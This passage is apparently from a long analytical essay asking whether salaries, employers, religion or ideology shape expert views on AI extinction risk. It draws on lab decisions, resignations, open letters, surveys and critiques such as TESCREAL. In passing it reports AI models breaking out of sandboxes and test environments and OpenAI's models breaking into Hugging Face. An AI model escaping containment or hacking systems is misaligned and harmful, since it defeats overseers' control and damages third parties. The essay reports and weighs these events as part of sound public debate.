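| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Expected if customers wouldn't trust it | Expected |
| Anthropic delays its next model alone (November) | Not expected, unless the delay is cheap | Expected |

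Four of the six actions fit both explanations, so they don't help much in choosing between them. OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model count against the crude idea that companies invent dangers to advertise their products, because a company has no reason to withhold a product over a danger it made up. But they only show that OpenAI takes hacking and disobedient software seriously, which a company could do while thinking the idea of extinction absurd.

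The broken pledge is the best evidence for self-interest, since Anthropic made the promise when keeping it required little sacrifice and withdrew it as competition grew. But it also counts against Ng's fourth incentive, the wish to play savior, because a company with that motive would have kept the pledge, or at least kept quiet about changing it. A company that sincerely believed in the danger might also conclude that stopping would give the lead to less careful rivals. The change shows fairly clearly that there are limits to what Anthropic will give up for safety, but it is weak evidence about whether the company believes in the danger.

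The six-week delay is the best evidence of sincerity. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it and called it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four new models since mid-October.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the delay. Amodei announced it only after the share sale, and Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November. Outsiders don't know whether the training would otherwise have started on time. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, so investors didn't seem to mind, though the shares had been volatile since the sale and the rise may have had other causes. Democrats were also about to take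 control of Congress, and a company hoping to shape their legislation might think a six-week delay worthwhile.

Critics disagree about what Anthropic is trying to achieve. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei wants government regulation because it would crush new competitors. It adds that METR, a nonprofit he favors as an evaluator, gets some of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that the September essay may have been meant to prevent government regulation by offering self-regulation instead.

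Amodei's November proposals make The Tribune's version less likely. He asked for a law that would let the government block both the release and the internal use of a model it considered unsafe, which someone trying to keep the government out would be unlikely to ask for. The proposals don't rule out The American Conservative's version, because an established company could probably cope with such a law better than a new company could. But a waiting period for models that advance the frontier mainly slows down the leading company, and Anthropic is usually in the lead or close to it. The connections between Anthropic and METR are a good reason to want evaluators from elsewhere too, but they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

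### People with nothing to sell

Most of the incentives Ng describes apply to companies or their founders. Geoffrey Hinton is retired and has no AI model to sell, no investors to impress and no competitors he would want regulated, yet his estimate of the risk is higher than many executives'. University researchers who warn about AI are mostly in the same position. If Ng's account explains their warnings at all, it must be by the appeal of attention and the chance to play savior.

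People who defend incentive explanations reply that attention, grants and status are rewards too. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describes the AI safety movement as a network of organizations that fund one another and have personal ties going back a decade. Wilcox extends this description to journalism. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which offers news organizations grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more.

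Grants can affect how many people work on AI risk and how often the public hears about it, but they are a less convincing explanation of why someone believes in it. Funders who worry about AI probably choose mostly applicants who already do. Researchers who can get a grant to study AI risk can usually also get money for ordinary AI research, often much more.

The attention explanation has a different problem, since skeptics get attention too. Newspapers quote LeCun when he calls the danger nonsense, and Ng's letters reach a large audience. A desire for attention might explain why people on both sides express themselves so strongly, but it can't explain why Hinton became alarmed and LeCun didn't. Whether a warning raises someone's status depends on who hears it. It may earn respect at an AI safety conference and ridicule in a university department where most people think the subject is silly.

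The results of the AI Impacts surveys are even harder to explain by rewards. About half of the researchers who answered the latest survey put the risk at 10% or more, though nobody receives a grant, an interview or a favorable law for answering. The incentives Ng describes might help explain which of these researchers the public hears from and how dramatic they sound, but most of them have never publicly warned about AI.

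## Whether pay and employers shape what researchers say

In 1935, the novelist Upton Sinclair wrote that it is difficult to get a man to understand something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". People who worry about AI risk often use this to explain calm among researchers at AI companies, who earn a great deal by building AI and would probably earn less if governments restricted it. Andrew Ng raised a similar question about the other side when he asked what people gain by warning about AI.

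A salary could affect what researchers believe, as Sinclair claimed. It could instead affect only what they say, or who takes the job and stays in it.

These effects should look different when a researcher leaves the company. If her pay only kept her quiet, she should soon start warning publicly about AI risk and describe worries she had before she left. If it distorted her beliefs, she should become more worried once the money stops, even in private. If the company simply hired people who weren't worried, leaving shouldn't change what she believes or says.

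### Four researchers who changed jobs

Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google from 2013, when it bought his small company, until May 2023. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. In March 2023, while he still worked there, CBS asked him whether AI might wipe out humanity. He said it was "not inconceivable" and that he would say no more. By May he was explaining the danger at length.

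Hinton's belief had changed before he left Google. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. He reached this conclusion while Google was still paying him, so his salary hadn't stopped him from understanding the problem, though it apparently affected how much he said about it. He was also 75 and ready to retire, so he probably gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. He gained freedom to speak and a very large audience.

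Money may never have been Geoffrey Hinton's main reason for building AI. In 2015 The New Yorker reported that he doubted governments would use advanced AI well. When someone asked why he kept doing the research, he replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025. According to *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (Observer, 2026), Meta had become less favorable to his research as it focused on catching up with competitors. His new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation. If Meta had been keeping him from admitting to worries about AI, he could have admitted to them after leaving. But *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the summer's hacking incidents on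 "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain AI agents.

He was just as dismissive at Meta in 2024. His main reason was still the limits of language models when he spoke in Paris in September 2026, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. As far as anyone can tell, changing jobs did not affect what he believed or said.

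That makes it unlikely that Meta was silencing him, but it doesn't show that money has no effect on what he believes, because both jobs gave him a reason to be calm about AI risk. Meta had its open models to protect. At AMI Labs, he needs investors to fund a technology that he hopes could lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", and they may hesitate if they think such a machine would be dangerous. Still, his criticism of language models was inconvenient for Meta, which was spending heavily on them, so his salary there is a poor explanation for that part of his view.

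It would be more informative to follow someone from a job that rewards calm to one that rewards alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo made roughly this move when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, so Kokotajlo kept his. He couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

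He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios of very fast and dangerous progress in AI, so he has a professional interest in people taking such scenarios seriously. But his new job can't have caused his worry about AI, because he had worked for organizations that study AI risk before he joined OpenAI in 2022. Two years of pay from OpenAI don't seem to have reduced that worry. He did lose trust in OpenAI, and he became free to say so.

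Kokotajlo has also changed his views at least once in a way that went against his new interest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic in July 2026, after employees of several AI companies published a joint letter about the pace of AI development.

Jacob Coxon signed that letter while he worked at Anthropic. His name is on the list of signatories that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier* on the day the letter came out, six weeks before he resigned. So he was already concerned about AI when he left, but he expressed that concern more strongly in his resignation posts. The letter was cautious, whereas the posts accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he had at first decided only to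 leave.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is skeptical about superintelligence. In an interview with Cerf (*Michael I. Jordan on AI*, 2026), he said that young people who resign from AI companies know they will attract attention, and that resigning lets them feel virtuous and look important. He added that they claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options. He described many of them as naive people from the humanities who don't do engineering.

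Little of this fits Coxon, who trained as a mathematician and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Jordan was partly right about the options, because Coxon kept shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. But those shares would probably lose value if governments adopted the temporary ban on improving AI models that he suggested, so his warnings went against his financial interest.

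His incentives have changed since then. In November he called his OpenAI shares "blood money" at a Stanford event but admitted that he liked money, and people on social media ridiculed him. A few days later he promised to give the full value of the shares to AI safety organizations. He also plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in AI safety research, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). If he does, his job may depend on other people worrying about AI, so his September posts are better evidence of his sincerity than similar statements he makes later.

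None of the four fit the pattern we would expect from Sinclair's remark, in which researchers become worried only after the salary stops. But four famous cases can't rule that pattern out. Journalists write about researchers who resign in alarm. They have no reason to notice someone who leaves an AI company to teach and becomes more worried over five years, or an employee who arrives worried and gradually calms down.

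### Employees who warn and stay

The joint letter "Pacing the Frontier" was published on July 28, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. All 1,134 of its original signatories worked at companies building frontier AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" that progress would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development.

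The letter is evidence that pay doesn't reliably stop people from seeing or mentioning the danger. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who presumably have more money at stake than almost anyone. It is weaker evidence of courage, because signing it mostly didn't mean defying an employer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

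The wording also makes it hard to tell what the signatories believe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "emerging risks" could refer to models that sometimes break out of test environments or to machines that replace humanity. He suspected that many signatories had the second meaning in mind but that readers would think of the first. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks this was a sensible way to get more signatures. It probably was, but it also means we can't assume that the signatories expect a catastrophe.

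Employees were at least more willing to give their names than they had been two years earlier. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection when they voiced concerns. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, whereas 867 of the 2026 letter's original 1,134 signatories gave theirs. Researchers could have become more worried, or they could have been more willing to sign because their companies now approved. The two letters also asked for different things. Even with the companies' approval, nearly a quarter of the 2026 signatories stayed anonymous.

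The share of employees who signed differed a lot between companies. Andrew Trask, whose count thezvi reproduces, divided each company's signatures on the evening of July 28 by the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. All three pay their researchers very well, so pay probably doesn't explain the fivefold difference. Anthropic's reputation for caution attracts people who are already worried, and employees there could also see that their chief executive had signed.

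Some employees go further than the letter. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reports that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and that the company had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent AI in line with human values. Hubinger evidently kept his job after saying this.

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni replied that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence, and most of the researchers'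 former colleagues probably can't either. That uncertainty may be enough to make those colleagues more careful, whatever the true reason for the firings, and the three wrote that this was already happening.

There is fairly good evidence that employment affects what researchers say, at least about their own companies, but much less evidence that it makes them believe AI is safe.

### Why people build what they fear

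If many people at AI companies already believe the danger is real, the harder question is why they keep working there. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky discuss this in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with a version of the salary argument that doesn't require anyone to be deluded. An engineer at OpenAI may think AI will probably kill everyone whether or not she works there. Her working there adds almost nothing to the danger, and she earns a six- or seven-figure salary in the meantime. Each engineer's incentives therefore push her toward a result none of them wants. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is some truth in this, and quote Elon Musk saying that since AI was going to happen anyway, he would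 "rather be a participant" than a spectator. But they think the argument overstates how calculating people are.

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on ordinary human weaknesses, including the tendency to get used to danger. Engineers generally design a bridge to have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei has calmly put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25%, at least 10,000 times higher. Yudkowsky and Soares also blame the optimism that makes people underestimate how hard a new project will be. They suspect that an estimate like 20%, in a field where nobody has yet succeeded even once, mostly means that the person giving it can't deny the risk and doesn't want to alarm people.

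The comparison with bridges is incomplete because engineers can prevent a dangerous bridge by refusing to build it, whereas Amodei thinks other companies will build advanced AI whatever Anthropic does. Someone who believed that the chance of catastrophe was 20% without Anthropic and 18% with it could reasonably work there, even though no bridge engineer would accept an 18% risk. The question is then whether Anthropic lowers the risk or raises it by speeding up the race, and the answer doesn't depend on whether its staff have become used to danger.

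Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many executives accept the argument for extinction without really feeling it, much as Rob Bensinger said of machine-learning researchers. As an example, they cite a remark that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They can't imagine that anyone who had taken in what this meant would say it.

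Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his account supports this for OpenAI. He wrote that many people there "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they had to get there first. This suggests that money and ambition may have less effect on how dangerous employees think AI is than on how dangerous they think their competitors are. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. An investigator could test this by asking employees of each company, and researchers who work for neither, how much worse it would be if a particular rival built superintelligence first.

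Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a selection effect. They spoke to many future heads of AI companies before the companies existed, and say that almost all of them had seen the arguments that AI could cause human extinction. In their view, people who took the arguments fully seriously didn't start AI companies, so the founders were people who had convinced themselves that things would be fine.

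This last suggestion would be the easiest to check, because some of the founders wrote down what they thought at the time. But the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares quote doesn't clearly support it. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that he didn't feel what he wrote. But if they can dismiss a founder's alarming statements as insincere and treat his reassuring ones as self-deception, then his statements can't test their suggestion. They call much of this guesswork, and their case that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on any of it. They also say that people don't need an unusual psychology to do something profitable whose harms are distant and easy to doubt.

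### Comparing researchers by employer

Individual stories can't show how common an effect is. Researchers in other fields have compared large numbers of experts who know the same science but work for different kinds of employers.

In *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) surveyed members of the public and of the Society of Toxicology, the American professional body for toxicologists, on basic ideas such as whether dose matters and whether animal tests can predict harm to people. The toxicologists were divided on the value of animal tests, and those in industry tended to see chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

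Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, asked 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, especially nuclear waste. Scientists at universities or in state and local government tended to see greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organizations or in private laboratories. This difference remained after Barke and Jenkins-Smith took the scientists' fields into account. That check matters because life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and some employers may hire more from one field than another.

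No survey of AI researchers seems to have settled whether company and university researchers differ in the same way. The AI Impacts surveys have some of the largest samples, but they probably include too few people from the leading companies to tell. If only 30 respondents worked at those companies, the share of them who gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so a 15-point gap between them and university researchers could easily be due to chance.

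Even a large and certain difference wouldn't show that employers influence beliefs. Suppose half of all young AI researchers are concerned about AI risk, but only 30% of people who have worked at one company for five years are. At least three processes could produce this gap.

| Process | Concerned when hired | Concerned among those still there after five years | Concerned among those who left |
|---|---|---|---|
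| The job changes people's minds | 50% | 30% | 30–50% |
| Concerned people don't take the job | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Concerned people leave | 50% | 30% | 80% |

The last row assumes that 40 of every 100 people hired leave within five years, and that 32 of those 40 are concerned. In all three cases, a survey of the company's experienced staff would find that 30% are concerned. Surveying new employees as well would identify the case in which concerned people don't take the job, but to tell the other two apart, an investigator would have to follow people after they leave. Concerned people do leave, as Kokotajlo and Coxon did, but nobody knows how often.

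Frances Lynn (1986) found signs of selection in a survey of 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, whose job is to protect workers' health. Those in industry were more politically conservative than those in government and universities, and tended to make scientific assumptions under which a substance was less likely to count as a risk. Companies seem unlikely to have made them conservative, so their politics may have influenced both where they worked and how they judged risks.

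Anthropic and the safety teams at other AI companies attract people who are already worried about AI risk. If their pay then makes them slightly less worried, the two effects could cancel out, and a survey would find no difference between researchers at companies and universities even though pay was changing people's minds.

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 could have been a much better test, because it changed the finances of thousands of employees on the same day, whatever they thought about AI risk. Most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026). People that rich can afford to lose their jobs, but until they sell their shares they also have more to lose from a slowdown. Confidential surveys before the sale, just after it, and a year after employees were free to sell would help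 show whether financial security or having more to lose affects what they believe. It is too late to begin that study at Anthropic, but The Standard reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

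## Explaining views on AI as religion or ideology

Some critics think that views about AI come from older religious or political ideas that people in the field have adopted without noticing. Employers can reward or discourage these views once people hold them. These critics mostly study books and communities, so their explanations don't depend on anyone admitting to a motive.

### Resemblance to religion

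Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared robotics with apocalyptic religion in an article (2008) and a book (2010), both with the main title *Apocalyptic AI*. He read popular science books by roboticists and futurists, above all Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and for the book he also interviewed researchers. He writes that early Jewish and Christian apocalypses had three main features: people felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's version, the body is a frustrating limitation, intelligent machines build the new world, and people enter it by copying their minds into computers.

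In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci makes the stronger claim that these beliefs are "the result of" apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture. He also thinks the promises benefit the people who make them by bringing robotics prestige and helping it win funding. This is an incentive explanation like Andrew Ng's, except that Ng thinks fear, rather than hope, attracts the money.

Anyone can check the comparison by reading the books. It fits Kurzweil well, since he believes he will never die. (The Maes-Garreau law grew out of the same hope of escaping death.) It fits concerned researchers much less well, because someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone expects an end of the world with no heaven after it. An essay for the Social Science Research Council partly addresses this mismatch by pointing out that in many stories about AI, as in apocalyptic texts, upheaval comes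 before the new Eden. But the upheaval in those stories is a necessary step toward paradise, whereas concerned researchers want to prevent it.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, extended the comparison to fear of AI in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his website, Idle Words. He criticized a book of the same name by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which argued that a machine able to improve itself could quickly become far more intelligent than people and destroy them while pursuing some goal of its own. Cegłowski calls this belief "Religion 2.0". In his account, the machine is all-powerful and all-knowing, and it is either kind or the Devil. Even committed atheists can join, because believers imagine building God instead of starting with faith in one. He also describes believers as feeling great urgency and needing money.

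He also gives eleven objections to Bostrom's argument itself. One is that even a huge advantage in intelligence doesn't guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. Matthew Gray replied to the talk point by point for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

But Cegłowski thinks people should hesitate even if they find Bostrom persuasive. He imagines visitors in robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour of talk you can't refute them, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so you should still conclude that they are a cult. He calls this the outside view, because it judges a belief by its form and context. People who believe in superintelligence are often very clever and can out-argue almost anyone, so he thinks losing an argument to them isn't a good reason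 to agree. He also thinks the belief has bad effects on those who hold it, because if trillions of future lives are at stake, no other problem seems worth working on, including the poverty around Silicon Valley.

The outside view is a sensible place to start, since many groups have predicted the end of the world without good reason. Their record is less informative than it looks, though, because nobody would be left to write down a correct prediction of extinction. Cegłowski's own opening example also shows why people can't stop at the outside view. In 1945, somebody asked whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Cegłowski calls this a legitimate concern, although it sounds as apocalyptic as anything in Bostrom. Physicists did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. He trusts them because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well,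 so he is judging the question by its content rather than by how it sounded.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci also addresses the content of these views, objecting that it is a very large leap from a machine that answers e-mail to a godlike one. The objection is weaker now that AI agents do much more than answer e-mail, but its merit doesn't depend on any connection between these views and Christianity.

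### Resemblance to capitalism

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up destroying civilization so that it can cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this AI resembles a technology company, which also pursues one goal obsessively and tries to destroy its competitors. The AI lacks what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. He argues that corporations lack it too, because capitalism doesn't reward the people in charge for using theirs. He concludes that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", expecting a superintelligent AI to stop at nothing because that was their own attitude.

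Chiang considered a simpler incentive explanation, that Google and Facebook were spreading fear of AI to distract people from how they make money. He rejected it because Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from such a distraction, was fairly complacent about AI. But Zuckerberg's complacency is also a problem for Chiang's own explanation, that people with a ruthless attitude project it onto AI. One of Chiang's examples of that attitude is Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things", so Zuckerberg should have been one of the most frightened people in the industry.

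Chiang had diagnosed projection in Silicon Valley as a whole. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex, that he is reluctant to say even his own patients are projecting unless he knows them very well. He says inexperienced therapists hear a woman worry that her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusive.

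Alexander's main objection is that people can find a resemblance between almost any two things. He offers a parody in which superstar physicists like Einstein imagine giant stars that suck up everything around them because the physicists themselves suck up university money that should go to the arts, yet black holes exist. Even a real similarity wouldn't help Chiang's case. Companies and superintelligent machines might behave alike because both pursue a goal without regard for everything else people value, and that would be a reason to worry about both.

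Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed Chiang's point. One commenter argued that Chiang was mainly attacking capitalism, and that comparing it to a dangerous AI doesn't imply that AI is safe. This reading fits most of Chiang's essay, but he also says that fears of AI, though genuine, don't reflect a real threat. Other people on the left accept the comparison and still worry about AI. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, by a writer for the socialist magazine, suggests that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange than a superintelligent AI, and criticizes the left for not taking AI seriously.

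Alexander's objection applies equally to the comparison with religion. Warnings about climate change describe an innocent past, a coming judgment and a need to repent by giving things up, yet they are right that the planet is warming. People who are hopeful about AI sound religious too. "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay published by the venture capital firm a16z, describes AI as possibly the best thing our civilization has ever created. If sounding religious counted against a view, it would count against both the hopeful and the worried views of AI.

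### Ancestry and the TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, focus more on where ideologies came from than on what they resemble. In their 2024 paper, which the human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal (2025) summarizes in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they asked which ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They studied leading figures' writings, journalists' findings about projects and funding, and scholarship on eugenics and related movements.

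Their answer is a group of seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL. These are transhumanism (using technology to enhance people radically), extropianism (settling space and creating posthuman minds), singularitarianism (expecting superhuman AI fairly soon), cosmism (much the same as extropianism), rationalism (a community that tries to reason better), effective altruism, and longtermism (giving great weight to the far future). Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym began as a way to save space, because whenever they mentioned someone like Bostrom, they had to list all the movements he was connected with.

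Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed. They also argue that the seven movements share members, billionaire backers, discriminatory attitudes and a vision of utopia or apocalypse. Torres used to be a longtermist, so some of their account draws on inside knowledge.

Using the historical connection to judge whether AI is dangerous would be an example of the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and epidemiologists aren't wrong to use it. But Gebru and Torres also make arguments that don't depend on where transhumanism came from. For example, they say that nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can make it safe.

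The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label identifies assumptions that outsiders can easily miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI built with present knowledge would wipe out humanity, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history. Both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but agree that citizens should elect their leaders. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone in the conversation as a believer in all the ideologies the label covers. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these movements.

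Torres similarly told Truthdig that the two camps share a vision of the future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody. So the TESCREAL account can't explain why Yudkowsky is alarmed and Andreessen isn't, since they share the ideology. It better explains why both take superhuman AI so seriously when Gebru, hearing about it more than ten years earlier, thought it was ridiculous.

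Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone trying to build AGI holds these views, but still think the ideologies drive the race. Their claim becomes hard to test if an ideology can drive people who don't believe in it. They could answer that the funders believe in it and decide what others work on. Investigators could check this by comparing what funders who believe in the ideology pay for with what other funders pay for.

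Their criticism that the case for working on AI risk relies on tiny probabilities has become less accurate. When Gebru first heard the case, it was that even a minute chance of extinction outweighs everything else because so many future people are at stake. Cegłowski also called enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities the hallmark of AI alarmism. Brennan replies that people who worry about AI mostly expect it soon and don't think the risk is tiny. The AI Impacts surveys support Brennan on this point. A researcher who gives extinction or permanent disempowerment a 10% chance can justify being worried without counting trillions of future people.

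Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts, since whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years. But Brennan also says that Torres can dismiss the whole bundle because Torres opposes economic growth and technological progress. This attributes Torres's view to Torres's own ideology.

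### How a community spreads its views

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues focus more on how people pass these ideas on than on where the ideas came from. They describe people who worry about AI as an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom and finds the forums. She decides on a career in reducing AI risk and goes to work for a company that builds language models, where she still reads the forums in her spare time. By then the community has influenced her opinions, her job and probably her choice of friends.

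Ahmed made a broader version of the case in a talk at UC Santa Cruz (2025). She asked how speculation about AGI went from a niche thought experiment to something that policymakers and journalists treat as inevitable. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she treats familiar stories about AI as political artifacts that affect what governments fund and how journalists describe new technology.

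This kind of study gives outsiders a better reason for caution than ancestry does. If a hundred safety researchers learned what they know from the same forums and rely on one another's forecasts, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than a handful of independent opinions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related criticism, that these researchers escaped academia's faults but perhaps lost some of its strengths by building their own intellectual world.

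Critics of AI safety have a community too. Ahmed's paper and the TESCREAL paper appeared in the same special issue of the journal First Monday. The issue's editors believe that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science journals, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. A fair study would also examine how much the critics rely on one another.

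Ahmed and colleagues think these ideas became mainstream in 2022 partly because of money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX supported longtermist projects. But FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and public concern about AI grew much faster afterwards. The organizations he had funded may have been ready to take advantage of the new interest, but ChatGPT's release probably mattered more than his grants.

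### Who became concerned, and when

Geraci's and Cegłowski's accounts both imply that if apocalyptic ideas in Western culture cause these beliefs, people educated elsewhere should be less likely to expect transcendent machines, though neither writer made this a formal prediction. In the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, those with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI decades sooner than those with first degrees from North America. This is the opposite of what we would expect if Geraci's explanation covered everyone who thinks powerful AI is coming soon. But his claim was about machines that offer eternal life, and the survey question was only about performance. Testing his claim would require asking researchers in several countries whether they expect people to copy their minds into computers.

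In the synopsis of his talk, reproduced on timboucher.ca, Cegłowski calls apocalyptic ideas a hazard that "preferentially infects smart people". Famous cases don't help much in testing this, because sceptics such as LeCun and Ng are very clever too. A proper test would compare people with equal knowledge of AI, since clever people might otherwise be more concerned simply because they understand it better.

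The timing of people's concern is more informative. Bengio had known both the arguments and people who believed them for years, but he became alarmed only in the months after ChatGPT came out. In the same period, Hinton publicly changed his mind and researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved to much earlier dates. Religious instincts don't change much in a few months. If they caused the worry, people should become concerned when they meet the idea or the people who believe in it, whatever AI can do at the time.

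ChatGPT differs from the signs, such as comets, that have often led people to convert to a religion, because a machine that writes fluently is more likely to appear if human-level AI is close, while a comet is no more likely to appear when the world is about to end than at any other time. Comparing ChatGPT to such a sign is therefore a weak defense of the religious explanation. A better defense is that a machine that talks may arouse religious feelings that a chess program doesn't. Researchers who became concerned after reading test results, without spending much time talking to a chatbot, would be evidence against this.

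Concern about AI is also older than the communities that critics describe. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more efficient. Alexander writes that Bostrom at Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago, developed the modern argument, and that Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers supported it before Silicon Valley's billionaires did. Torres could fairly answer that Bostrom belonged to the extropian movement in the 1990s, but Wiener and Hinton are much harder to connect to the communities Torres describes.

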